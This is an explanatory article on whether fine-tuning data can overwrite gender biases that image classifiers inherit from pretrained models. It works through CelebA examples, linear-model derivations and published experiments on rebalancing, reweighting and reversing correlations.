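# Overwriting pretrained biases by changing the composition of fine-tuning data

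## What does a fine-tuned model inherit, and what can its new data change?

A pretrained model is a neural network that has been trained on a large general dataset and is then used as the starting point for a new task. Fine-tuning is the further training that adapts it to that task, usually on a much smaller dataset. Developers build many image and text classifiers this way because a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples are rarely enough to train a good network from scratch. The fine-tuned model inherits useful features from the pretrained one, such as sensitivity to edges, textures and the shapes of faces, but it can also inherit associations that are unwanted in the new task.

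When a classifier decides whether the person in a photograph has blond hair, hair colour is the core feature because it determines the right answer. Gender is a spurious feature because it predicts the answer in many photo collections but does not determine it. *DDB* (2025), a paper on correcting spurious correlations, draws the distinction with this example. The example comes from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes like hair colour and eyeglasses. Women make up about 94% of the people labelled blond there, according to *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023), so a network that relies on gender will classify most of those photographs correctly.

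In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on 162,770 CelebA photographs, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. The network classified 94.8% of test images correctly overall, but only 41.1% in the group where it was least accurate. Because blond men made up less than 1% of the training images, a model could misclassify all of them and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy on data with the same proportions.

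A result like this could come from the fine-tuning data, where the new photographs contain the correlation, or from the pretrained model, which may already have been strongly sensitive to gender. If a fine-tuned model relies on a spurious feature because of its pretraining, that reliance is an inherited bias. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) defines bias transfer as the tendency of a source model's biases to persist after adaptation to the new task.

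A fine-tuned model can inherit bias involving a label that the pretrained model never saw. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) built a biased starting point by training a network only to tell men from women. The network had no output for hair colour, but it had a well-developed gender signal that the fine-tuning data could connect to a new label. Salman and colleagues also built source models that already held a full association between being male and being old, then fine-tuned them on the same kind of age task.

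### A fine-tuning set of 1,000 faces

The fine-tuning data is the part a developer can usually change. Suppose it holds 1,000 faces, half of them blond (the positives) and half not (the negatives), and suppose half the people are women. The correlation level is the share of positives who are women:

$$\text{correlation level} = \frac{N(\text{women, blond})}{N(\text{women, blond}) + N(\text{men, blond})}$$

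With 400 women and 100 men among the positives, the correlation level is 400/500, or 80%. The other 100 women and 400 men are the negatives. The table shows the sizes of the four label and gender groups at three correlation levels.

| | 80% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 400 | 250 | 100 |
| Blond men | 100 | 250 | 400 |
| Non-blond women | 100 | 250 | 400 |
| Non-blond men | 400 | 250 | 100 |
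| Accuracy of guessing "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Images replaced, starting from 80% | 0 | 300 | 600 |

A counterexample is a training image in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. If the network associates women with blond hair, the counterexamples are blond men and non-blond women. At 80%, there are 200 counterexamples.

Rebalancing means changing the data until gender no longer predicts the label. To get from 80% to 50%, the developer replaces 150 images of blond women with 150 of blond men, and 150 of non-blond men with 150 of non-blond women. This changes 300 images, or 30% of the set, and brings the number of counterexamples to 500. Each ten-point step requires replacing 100 images.

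Correlation reversal goes past balance. At 20%, the table is the mirror image of the one at 80%, so gender predicts the label just as well as before, but in the opposite direction. This would teach the opposite bias to a network that had none to begin with. But a pretrained network may already be biased. Reversal could counteract that bias, whereas balanced data alone only stops reinforcing it, though reversal may also overcorrect.

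A 50% share of women among the positives is balanced only because the set has equal numbers of women and men. In a set of 600 women and 400 men, gender would not predict hair colour if women made up 60% of the positives.

A developer can reach a new correlation level by collecting new images, as in the table, or by reweighting the old ones so that some count for more in training. Going from 80% to 50% by reweighting means multiplying the weight of each of the 200 counterexamples by 2.5 and that of each of the other 800 images by 0.625, so that every group has a total weight of 250. The proportions now match the balanced set, but the network still trains on the same 100 blond men. A standard formula from survey statistics, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, puts the effective size of the reweighted set at 640 images. Reweighting to 20% reduces it to about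 308. Reweighting also can't add blond men to a set that has none.

A cruder way to balance the data is to discard images. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, balanced a set of online biographies by discarding some of those with the more common pronoun in each occupation. Doing the same with the 1,000 faces would leave 100 in each of the four groups, or 400 overall.

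Giving extra weight to a few images can achieve little, because a large network can memorise them. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, including the one where it later failed on test images. They then trained it to minimise the loss on its worst group instead of the average loss, which in effect gives that group more weight. Worst-group test accuracy stayed at 41.1%, but it rose to 88.3% when they also stopped training early, before the network had fitted every image. So how well a dataset corrects a bias depends on the number of distinct counterexamples and the training procedure, as well as the correlation level. Wang and Russakovsky tried both collecting images and reweighting them, and reweighting brought much of the benefit but not all.

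### Measuring the bias

Suppose we test a fine-tuned classifier on 1,000 faces, where 80% of the blond people are women and 80% of the non-blond people are men. It correctly labels 380 of the 400 blond women and 60 of the 100 blond men as blond. It also wrongly labels 40 of the 100 non-blond women and 20 of the 400 non-blond men as blond. Its overall accuracy is 88%.

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that a classifier wrongly labels positive. Here it is 40% for women and 5% for men, so the FPR difference, women minus men, is 0.35. The difference is positive when the classifier over-predicts the attribute on women and negative when it over-predicts it on men. A classifier that relied on gender alone would have a difference of 1.

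The ideal FPR difference is zero, but a classifier that labels everyone blond also scores zero, and moving the decision threshold can change the difference without changing what the network has learned. Wang and Russakovsky therefore set the threshold so that the share of predicted positives equals the true share. They also report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive above a random negative. A smaller FPR difference is little improvement if the AUC also falls sharply.

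Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. In the example it is 60%, the accuracy for both blond men and non-blond women. Unlike the FPR difference, it accounts for errors on positives, but it doesn't show whether a group's accuracy is low because of the spurious feature or because its images are hard to classify for some other reason.

A more direct test is to insert the spurious feature into an image and see whether the prediction changes. Salman and colleagues did this with a yellow square, which they had added to some of the dog pictures used for pretraining. They measured the share of correctly classified images that the classifier got wrong once the square was added. Since nothing else in the image changed, the square must have caused these errors.

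Nobody can paste gender onto a face so cleanly. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, came close by using an image-editing model to change the apparent sex of people in CelebA photographs. Human annotators threw out the bad edits, which left 230 of 720. A standard hair-colour classifier changed its answer on 10.26% of the edited faces. On the ordinary test set, the same classifier had a gap of 47.10 percentage points between men and women with the same true hair colour. (This gap is the largest difference between the sexes in how often the classifier gives a particular answer, so it covers missed positives as well as false ones.)

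Training the classifier to give the same answer before and after an edit cut the changed predictions to 2.53%, but the gap grew to 51.01 points. Jung and colleagues trace this to features such as hair length, which correlate with sex but which the edit is supposed to leave unchanged. A classifier can stop relying on jawlines and beards, start relying on long hair, and score much better on the insertion test while treating men and women as unequally as before. This complicates work on overwriting bias because apparent reliance on gender may be reliance on any of many visible features that correlate with it.

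### Separating the pretrained model from the data

None of these measures shows where a bias came from. An FPR difference of 0.35 could come entirely from the fine-tuning photographs. To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers can fine-tune two pretrained models, one more biased than the other, on the same data with the same procedure, and compare the results. If the more biased model ends at 0.35 and the other at 0.20, the difference in pretraining accounts for the extra 0.15. The remaining 0.20 comes from the new data or from something the two pretrained models share.

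Wang and Russakovsky compared their gender-trained network with the most biased of three controls, which they had trained to recognise hats, bangs and chubby faces. This standard is demanding but sensible, because hats and bangs are also associated with gender. Salman and colleagues instead varied the composition of the pretraining data. They trained one source model to tell young faces from old on 1,000 young men, 4,000 young women, 4,000 old men and 1,000 old women, the same 80/20 split as in the worked example. They trained the other on 2,500 of each group.

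When the new data is limited, a network trained from scratch on it is an imperfect control for inherited bias. It inherits nothing, but it is also a much worse classifier than a fine-tuned model, so comparing the two mixes a difference in bias with a difference in competence.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) extended the control to a two-by-two design for language models. It crossed two pretrained models with two sets of instruction data, repeated each combination with three random seeds, and scored the results on 32 cognitive biases, such as a preference for "90% survival" over "10% mortality". Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. The two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining text from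 that of architecture.

Other studies correlate bias before fine-tuning with bias after it, which is weaker evidence. Steed and colleagues found a correlation across occupations in RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, but most of it disappeared once they accounted for the fine-tuning data. The web text used for pretraining and the biographies used for fine-tuning both associate nurses with women, so the two measurements would agree even if the model had inherited no bias from pretraining. A missing correlation can also mislead. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) built systems for captioning images and answering questions about them on top of ten versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. They kept the later training identical and found no statistically significant relation between bias before and after. With only ten models, though, even a correlation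 of 0.61 missed the usual threshold for significance.

Comparing successive versions of one model is more informative when done answer by answer. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) looked at questions that have many valid answers, such as naming a random butterfly, but to which a fine-tuned model keeps giving the same one. For the preferences that best survived rewording of the question, the pretrained version had the same favourite 62.3% of the time, compared with 20.7% for those that survived it least.

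### Two assumptions

Wang and Russakovsky observe that people often think it obvious whether a fine-tuned model inherits its pretrained model's biases, but disagree about the answer. Some expect biased features to carry over because fine-tuning builds on what the pretrained model already represents. The review *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states that biases tend to propagate from source models to the tasks built on them. Steed and colleagues call this claim, when applied to social stereotypes, the "bias transfer hypothesis". They distinguish a weaker version, in which the pretrained model mostly but not wholly determines the later harm.

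The opposing view is that fine-tuning will overwrite pretrained biases. Steed and colleagues supported this view when they found that reducing RoBERTa's stereotypes before fine-tuning did little to reduce bias in the finished classifier, and that the makeup of the fine-tuning data explained far more of that bias. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) say that concluding from such work that pretrained biases do not transfer is a "dangerous assumption". In their tests, gender biases in matching pronouns to occupations correlated at 0.94 or more before and after prompting. However, prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so this result can't show what fine-tuning overwrites.

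If biased features carry over, the model with the biased starting point should still do worse than the control after both have trained on balanced data. If fine-tuning overwrites those features, the difference should vanish, perhaps even when the data is still far from balanced. Experiments on small image networks in 2022 and 2023 produced both outcomes. Wang and Russakovsky removed most of the bias with modest changes to the fine-tuning data, while Salman and colleagues still found bias after fine-tuning on equal numbers of men and women.

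## Why would fine-tuning leave a pretrained association in place?

A simple linear classifier can show how fine-tuning erases an inherited association in one case and leaves it untouched in another. It multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and outputs yes or no depending on the score's sign. Suppose it has two features, a core feature $c$ and a spurious feature $s$, and that both features and the label $y$ are each either 1 or −1. In the hair-colour task, $c = 1$ means that the hair looks blond, $s = 1$ that the person is a woman, and $y = 1$ that the correct label is "blond". The score is $w_c c + w_s s$.

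Pretraining sets the starting weights, so an inherited bias is a starting value of $w_s$ well above zero. Calculations with two weights can only illustrate what happens in a network with millions, and deep networks behave differently in important ways. But the calculations show which properties of the new data could matter.

### Directions that the new data does not cover

Fine-tuning typically uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If the loss on an example is half the squared difference between score and label, its gradient with respect to the weights $w = (w_c, w_s)$ at the input $x = (c, s)$ is

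$$(w \cdot x - y)\,x$$

The bracket is a single number, the error on that example, so each example can move the weights only along its own input, forwards or backwards. Any amount of training can therefore move the weights only along combinations of the inputs in the data. The set of all such combinations is the span of the data. Salman and colleagues use this argument to explain why bias can transfer. They define a bias as a direction in input space to which the classifier is highly sensitive. If that direction is at right angles to every fine-tuning input, fine-tuning doesn't change the classifier's sensitivity to it.

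If the data has fewer examples than each input has numbers, some directions must be uncovered. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so 1,000 faces leave at least 149,528 directions uncovered. Few of these correspond to anything recognisable in a photograph, so they are less worrying than a case where two recognisable features always occur together.

Suppose the fine-tuning set has no counterexamples, so every input is either (1, 1) with label 1 or (−1, −1) with label −1. Any weights that add up to 1 fit this data perfectly. One pretrained model starts at (0.2, 0.8), relying mostly on gender, and another at (0.8, 0.2), relying mostly on hair. Both make zero error, so the gradient is zero and fine-tuning changes neither of them. A blond man is the input (1, −1). The first model scores him at −0.6 and answers "not blond", while the second scores him at +0.6 and gets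 him right. No test set with the same composition as the training data could tell the two apart. (Researchers have built language tasks with this same ambiguity to find out which of two features a pretrained model prefers.)

Fine-tuning can also change the weights substantially without changing the bias. A model with starting weights (0.5, 0.9) gives blond women a score of 1.4, the sum of the weights, which is too high. Gradient descent subtracts 0.2 from both weights and ends at (0.3, 0.7). This lowers the score for blond women to 1, but the score for blond men, which is the difference between the weights, stays at −0.4.

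Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, proved a general result of this kind for logistic loss, the usual loss for yes-or-no classification. According to their Theorem 4.1, gradient descent from initial weights $w_{\text{init}}$, with a suitable learning rate, converges to

$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

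Here $W_{\text{ref}}$ is the subspace that contains the fine-tuning inputs. The first term lies inside it and depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second term is the part of the initial weights at right angles to this subspace, and fine-tuning leaves that part unchanged.

The proof starts with initial weights that lie inside the subspace. The loss has a single lowest point there, and gradient descent reaches it. If the initial weights also have a part outside the subspace, that part doesn't affect the score of any training example, so it doesn't affect any gradient. Training then follows the same path as before, with that part added as a constant.

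The theorem requires that the inputs lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the input space, and that the loss have a minimum. Logistic loss has no minimum if some set of weights classifies every example correctly, because scaling those weights up always reduces the loss further. This limits where the theorem applies, since large networks often fit every training example. Without a minimum, the part of the weights inside the subspace grows indefinitely, but the part outside it still doesn't change.

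The two-feature example also breaks this condition, so it uses squared loss. For squared loss, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, give the counterpart result that when many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, gradient descent ends at the one closest to where it started. In the terms of Theorem 4.1, the part set by the data is (0.5, 0.5) for both pretrained models. The first model keeps an inherited part of (−0.3, 0.3), and the second keeps (0.3, −0.3).

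### What counterexamples change, and how fast

Suppose the data also includes some counterexamples with the correct labels: blond men, (1, −1) with label 1, and non-blond women, (−1, 1) with label −1. A perfect fit now requires both $w_c + w_s = 1$ and $w_c - w_s = 1$, and the only solution is (1, 0). Because the data spans both directions, the final weights don't depend on the initial ones. This holds whether the counterexamples are half of the data or one in a thousand. In this idealised model, fine-tuning doesn't need balanced data to remove the bias, let alone reversed data.

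The share of counterexamples does determine how long this takes. Let $p$ be that share and $\eta$ the learning rate, and let the loss be the mean over the whole dataset. The first model scores a blond man at −0.6, which is 1.6 below the target of 1. Each gradient descent step multiplies this shortfall by $1 - 2\eta p$ (the 2 is the squared length of the input). With a learning rate of 0.05 and 1% counterexamples, the shortfall shrinks by 0.1% per step and the score crosses zero after about 470 steps. With 10% counterexamples, it takes about 47 steps.

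When the score for blond men crosses zero, the weights on hair and gender are both 0.5, so the model begins to classify blond men correctly while still relying on gender as much as on hair. Reducing the gender weight to 0.05 takes about 2,770 steps with 1% counterexamples and 276 with 10%. Both datasets eventually lead to the same weights, but a developer who stops after 500 steps would see a large benefit from adding counterexamples.

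Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse the endpoint for inputs with many dimensions. They assume that the label depends only on the core feature, apart from random noise, and that the data spans every direction. Plain least squares then learns no reliance on the spurious feature on average, however strongly the two features correlate, unless the correlation is perfect. Ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights that developers add to improve accuracy on new data, brings the reliance back. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest error on data like the training data lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and increases with the penalty, so tuning for ordinary accuracy favours some bias.

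In the two-feature model, the share of counterexamples matters again once the loss includes a penalty on the weights. With a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights, the spurious weight settles at 0.245 with 1% counterexamples, 0.04 with 10% and zero with 50%. When counterexamples are few, spreading the weight over both features lowers the penalty and reduces accuracy only slightly. The penalty also slowly shrinks the inherited part of the weights in uncovered directions, which would stay unchanged under Theorem 4.1.

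### Tests on ImageNet

Theorem 4.1 implies that pretraining can affect a model's answers only on inputs with some component outside the span of the fine-tuning data. To extend this idea to deep networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift between fine-tuning and use. In an in-support shift, every input the model receives in use could reasonably have come from the fine-tuning data, even if the proportions differ. In an out-of-support shift, some inputs could not have, such as night-time photographs for a model fine-tuned on daytime ones. They predicted that pretraining would help only with out-of-support shifts.

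They tested this on modified versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For one in-support shift, they gave half of the training images a colour tint specific to their class and the other half a random tint, while all the test images had random tints. A model that relied on tint would do worse on the test images, even though it had seen classes with the wrong tints in training. For the other in-support shift, they made half of the classes rare in training and common in testing. One out-of-support shift used tints that appeared only in the test images, and the other used photographs turned upside down.

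As a baseline, they trained an image network called ViT-B/32 from scratch and recorded how its accuracy on the shifted images rose with its accuracy on ordinary ones. They then fine-tuned two pretrained versions of the same architecture and measured each model's effective robustness, which is how far its accuracy on the shifted images exceeded what this trend predicted. Effective robustness was close to zero for both in-support shifts and substantial for both out-of-support shifts.

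So the pretrained networks relied on the class-specific tints about as much as the network trained from scratch. This supports the idea that fine-tuning data determines how a model uses the features that the data covers. However, the experiment tested whether pretraining protects against a bias in the fine-tuning data. It is only indirect evidence about overwriting, because neither pretrained network started with an association between tints and classes for fine-tuning to remove.

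Two further results fit the calculation about speed, since in both the starting point mattered more when the new data had less opportunity to change it. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues raised the share of class-specific tints from 50% to 90%, effective robustness rose above zero. They suggest that randomly tinted images had become so rare that the shift was close to out-of-support. They also fine-tuned a version of CLIP that could already classify the images. With a low learning rate or a short run, it remained substantially robust even to the in-support tint shift, though its overall accuracy was somewhat lower.

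Results on natural images were similar but less clear. The researchers sorted a set of sketches, and a separate set of paintings and other artistic renditions, by how much each image looked like an ordinary ImageNet photograph. Across 55 pretrained models, effective robustness was much higher on the unfamiliar-looking images, though only 162 of nearly 51,000 sketches counted as familiar. On a third collection, which closely resembles ImageNet, pretraining made little difference to either group. The researchers concluded that pretraining helps with new kinds of input and that new data corrects bias, which led them to try fine-tuning on just 64 carefully chosen faces.

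### A noisy core feature

In the two-feature model the core feature is never wrong, which is why any share of counterexamples eventually works. Hair colour in a photograph is less reliable, because of shadows, hats and coloured light. To model this, let the core feature be the label plus random noise with variance $v$. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, use a similar set-up with 100 noisy core features and 100 spurious ones. Let the two labels be equally common, and let the spurious feature, still 1 or −1, have correlation $r$ with the label and no relation to the noise. At the least-squares solution, the remaining error is uncorrelated with either feature, which gives two equations:

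$$(1+v)\,w_c + r\,w_s = 1, \qquad r\,w_c + w_s = r$$

Solving them for the spurious weight gives

$$w_s = \frac{vr}{1+v-r^2}$$

When the groups are equally large, $r$ is twice the correlation level minus one. The set of 1,000 faces in which 80% of the blond people are women therefore has $r = 0.6$. With $v = 1$, the spurious weight is 0.6/1.64, or 0.37.

| Correlation level | $r$ | Spurious weight, little noise ($v = 0.1$) | Spurious weight, much noise ($v = 1$) |
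|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −0.08 | −0.37 |

*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) explains where this weight comes from. Least squares puts less weight on a noisy feature because part of the feature's variation is unrelated to the label. With the core feature alone and $v = 1$, the best weight is 0.5 instead of 1. If group membership is available and correlates with the label, it supplies some of the missing information, and its weight grows with the noise. Khani and Liang derive this for unlimited data, so collecting more examples of the same composition doesn't remove the bias.

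Changing the composition of the fine-tuning data overwrites the pretrained association. With a noisy core feature, the correlation level determines both the final spurious weight and how quickly training reaches it. The final weight is zero only at 50%, among the levels in the table. Reversing the correlation makes the weight negative, so the model now associates men with blond hair.

### Reversal depends on when training stops

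Training to completion on balanced data brings the spurious weight to zero, while reversed data produces the opposite bias. Reversal may still be useful because real fine-tuning stops after a limited number of steps. Suppose pretraining ran to completion on noisy data ($v = 1$) at a correlation level of 80%, leaving a core weight of 0.39 and a spurious weight of 0.37. Fine-tuning then continues from these weights on new data with the same noise and a learning rate of 0.05. The table shows how the spurious weight changes at four correlation levels.

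| Correlation level of the new data | Start | 15 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 20% | 0.37 | 0.00 | −0.16 | −0.35 | −0.37 |

After 15 steps, data with a correlation level of 20% has cancelled the inherited weight, while balanced data has removed only about half of it. After 100 steps, balanced data has removed the weight too, but the 20% data has produced a bias almost as large as the original in the opposite direction. A milder reversal, to 40%, cancels the weight at 30 steps and overshoots by less. The best correlation level therefore depends on the length of training and the strength of the inherited bias. With a stronger bias or a shorter run, it would be further past balance.

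Reliance on a spurious feature can also rise and fall within a single training run. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) solved equations describing how a linear classifier learns from data where the spurious feature is large in scale and can classify 90% of examples correctly on its own. The classifier first aligned almost completely with the spurious feature, then gradually dropped it and learned the true rule. With their settings, the first process is about 160 times as fast as the second. Whether stopping early helps therefore depends on what the network would have learned next. It would leave this classifier near its most biased point, but it improved the face classifier that Sagawa and colleagues trained in 2019 to minimise worst-group loss.

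### Where deep networks depart from the linear case

The last layer of a deep network works like the linear classifier above, but its inputs are features computed by the earlier layers. Full fine-tuning changes those features too. If they change very little, the network behaves much like a model that is linear in its weights, and Evron and colleagues point out that results for linear regression then carry over. If they change substantially, the inherited part may change even in directions that the data doesn't cover.

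In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analyzed fine-tuning in a network with two linear layers. The gradient for the first layer is built from the training inputs, so the features change only in directions that the data spans. But the last layer also changes, and it applies to every input, so scores can shift in directions the data doesn't span, even though no training example indicates what they should be. Kumar and colleagues also prove that stopping early doesn't solve the problem when the pretrained features are good.

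"Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" compared full fine-tuning with last-layer retraining, which freezes every layer except the final classifier, on ten image datasets. On average, full fine-tuning was more accurate on images like the training data (85% against 83%) but less accurate on shifted images (59% against 66%). The paper studied useful features. An unwanted association in a feature direction that the fine-tuning data doesn't cover could presumably also weaken by accident, but a developer couldn't count on it.

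Freezing the earlier layers preserves both good and bad features. Suppose the frozen layers pass on a single feature, $0.2c + 0.8s$, where $c$ is hair color and $s$ is gender. The last layer can only rescale this feature, so gender always counts four times as much as hair. On balanced data without noise, least squares multiplies the feature by 0.29, and a blond man still gets a negative score of −0.18. If counterexamples exceed 62.5% of the data, the multiplier turns negative. Blond men are then classified correctly, but blond women are not, so the last layer can't classify both groups correctly at any correlation level. Real networks pass hundreds of features to the last layer, so some combination of them may separate hair from gender, but this isn't guaranteed.

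Salman and colleagues compared last-layer retraining with full fine-tuning on a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, that had learned during pretraining to associate a yellow square with dogs. They spread the square evenly across the classes of the fine-tuning data, so that it no longer predicted any class. Last-layer retraining left some of the bias in place, and full fine-tuning removed it.

Reversal can behave differently when several layers change together. Suppose the spurious weight is the product of two weights, one in each of two layers, and both equal 0.6, so that $w_s = 0.36$. The gradient for each is proportional to the other, so they stay equal and their product can never become negative. On reversed data both shrink towards zero and stop there. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) describes this for larger two-layer linear networks. When the two layers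 start out balanced in scale, reversing a learned association fails in theory, and in simulations it succeeds only because of rounding errors, after a drastic slowdown. Reversal succeeds when the layers differ in scale. Stalling at zero would help someone remove a bias without overcorrecting, but it depends on an exact balance that a pretrained network is unlikely to have.

Once a large network has memorised the blond men in its training set, those examples produce almost no error and therefore almost no gradient, so the network can keep relying on gender to predict hair colour. Sagawa and colleagues simulated this with 3,000 examples, of which 10% were counterexamples, and gave each group equal total weight in training. The best small model had an error of 28.5% on its worst group, while very large models fitted every training example and had a worst-group error of about 55%. In the hair-colour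 task, widening a ten-layer image network raised the worst-group error from 25.6% to more than 60%. When half of the simulated examples were counterexamples, the large models had a lower worst-group error than any of the small ones.

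## How far must the correlation in the fine-tuning data be shifted?

In the two-feature linear classifier, balanced data eventually removes an inherited association, but a short training run may need data skewed the opposite way. Wang and Russakovsky measured how far the correlation in the data must shift for a real image network. They used a ResNet-50 throughout and fine-tuned every layer. They tried 20 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty, kept the one with the lowest validation loss, and trained five copies of each model to get confidence intervals.

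### Which tasks inherit the bias

Wang and Russakovsky first tested whether a biased starting point matters. CelebA has 39 attributes besides gender. They dropped those that are very rare or very common, those with inconsistent labels, and those that look different on men and women, which left 14. They used three of these to train the control models and the other 11 as fine-tuning tasks. For each task they fine-tuned the gender-trained model and the three controls on 1,024 images, then compared the gender-trained model's FPR difference with that of the most biased control.

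On seven of the 11 tasks, the gender-trained model was no more biased than the controls. It was more biased on the other four: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. Four is fairly few for a network pretrained only to tell men from women. But the most biased control may also have inherited some bias, so the comparison could miss a smaller effect on some of the seven tasks.

Wang and Russakovsky then looked for what set the four apart. One candidate was the correlation level, because an existing gender signal is more useful for a task that correlates strongly with gender. Another was salience, which is how easily a network learns one feature compared with another when both predict the label equally well. They adopted a test of salience from *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, 2020). To compare eye bags with gender,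 the experimenter trains a network on a set in which half the people are women with eye bags and the other half are men without them, so either feature predicts the label perfectly. The network then scores a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations. If the scores separate women from men better than they separate people with eye bags from people without, gender is more salient. The experimenter then repeats the test with the pairing reversed. By this measure, eyeglasses are more salient than gender, and a slightly open mouth is less salient.

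They ran the comparison twice for each of 11 attributes, once at its natural correlation level and once on images selected to bring the level to 80%, and fitted a regression to the 22 results. The coefficient was 2.19 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 3.85) for correlation level and 1.30 (0.27 to 2.34) for the salience of gender relative to the attribute. So a biased starting point did more damage when the task correlated strongly with gender, and when the attribute was harder to learn than gender. The coefficients are on different scales, so they don't show which factor matters more. With only 11 attributes, the intervals are wide, and either effect could be less than a quarter of its estimate.

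The amount of fine-tuning data also mattered. Wang and Russakovsky trained on sets of 16 to about 130,000 images. The gender-trained and control models reached the same FPR difference at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. A network trained from scratch was less biased than either, but had a lower AUC until it trained on the full dataset.

Wang and Russakovsky attribute this eightfold difference to earrings being more salient than eye bags and less correlated with gender. The claim about correlation is hard to reconcile with Ramaswamy and colleagues' figures for CelebA, where women make up 97% of the people with earrings and men make up 71% of the people with eye bags. Unless the fine-tuning samples had quite different proportions, salience must account for most of the difference. Earrings were also among the four attributes with extra bias at 1,024 images, even though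 the two models had converged by 512. They had the least extra bias of the four, and the two analyses chose their control models differently, so this is probably a borderline case.

### Shifting the correlation level

A developer with 4,096 labelled faces might not need to worry about the choice of pretrained model. With fewer, the remaining option is to change the composition of the data. Wang and Russakovsky tested this with five starting points: random weights, a network trained on labelled images, two networks trained without labels (MoCo and SimCLR), and one trained to recognise places. The correlation level is the percentage of people with an attribute who are women. They fixed it in the test set at 20% for eye bags and 80% for blond hair. They then fine-tuned on 1,024 images at correlation levels from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points. Each set had equal numbers of men and women.

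For eye bags, the MoCo model had the highest AUC and the most bias. The table shows how both changed as the share of women among the positives rose, first with new images and then with the existing ones reweighted.

| Correlation level | New images: AUC | New images: FPR difference | Reweighting: AUC | Reweighting: FPR difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (same as test set) | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
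| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

At 20%, the model wrongly detected eye bags on men 46 percentage points more often than on women. With new images, a ten-point shift removed 41% of that difference without visibly lowering AUC. A twenty-point shift removed 89% of it and lowered AUC by 0.03. Eye bags were still associated with men in the data at that point, so removing most of the difference did not require balanced data.

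Raising the share of women among faces with eye bags from 20% to 30% would mean replacing 42 of the 1,024 fine-tuning images, or 4%. This assumes that eye bags are as common in the fine-tuning set as in CelebA, where about 20.4% of faces have them, according to Ramaswamy and colleagues. The set would then contain 209 faces with eye bags, and at 20%, 42 of these would be women. To reach 30%, the developer would replace 21 men who have eye bags with 21 women who have them. To keep the numbers of men and women equal, the developer would also replace 21 women without eye bags with 21 men without them. Going from 20% to 40% would take about 84 replacements. If half the faces had eye bags, each ten-point step would take about 102.

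Some of the AUC may be lost because the model stops relying on gender, rather than because it gets worse at recognising eye bags. Men with eye bags are over-represented in the test set too, so relying on gender improves the score there. If 20.4% of the test faces have eye bags, a classifier that used only gender would have an AUC of about 0.69 on this test set, compared with 0.50 on a balanced one.

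The results are less clear as evidence about inherited bias. MoCo is not the gender-trained network, and a network with no gender bias would learn one from fine-tuning data at a correlation level of 20%. Much of the initial −0.46 must therefore come from the fine-tuning photographs. For comparison, in the linear classifier with a noisy core feature ($v = 1$) and no inherited bias, the spurious weight at convergence falls by 41% when the correlation level goes from 20% to 30%, and by 72% when it goes to 40%. A weight and an FPR difference are different quantities, so the exact match at 30% is luck. But one would expect a drop of about this size from removing the correlation in the new data, even with no inherited bias to overwrite.

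The gender-trained and control models converged as the fine-tuning data grew, which is better evidence than the sweep for overwriting in the strict sense. The sweep is useful in practice because it shows that a pretrained model that would end up the most biased on the unchanged data can end up nearly unbiased after a modest change to that data. A developer can therefore choose the model for its accuracy and deal with the bias through the data.

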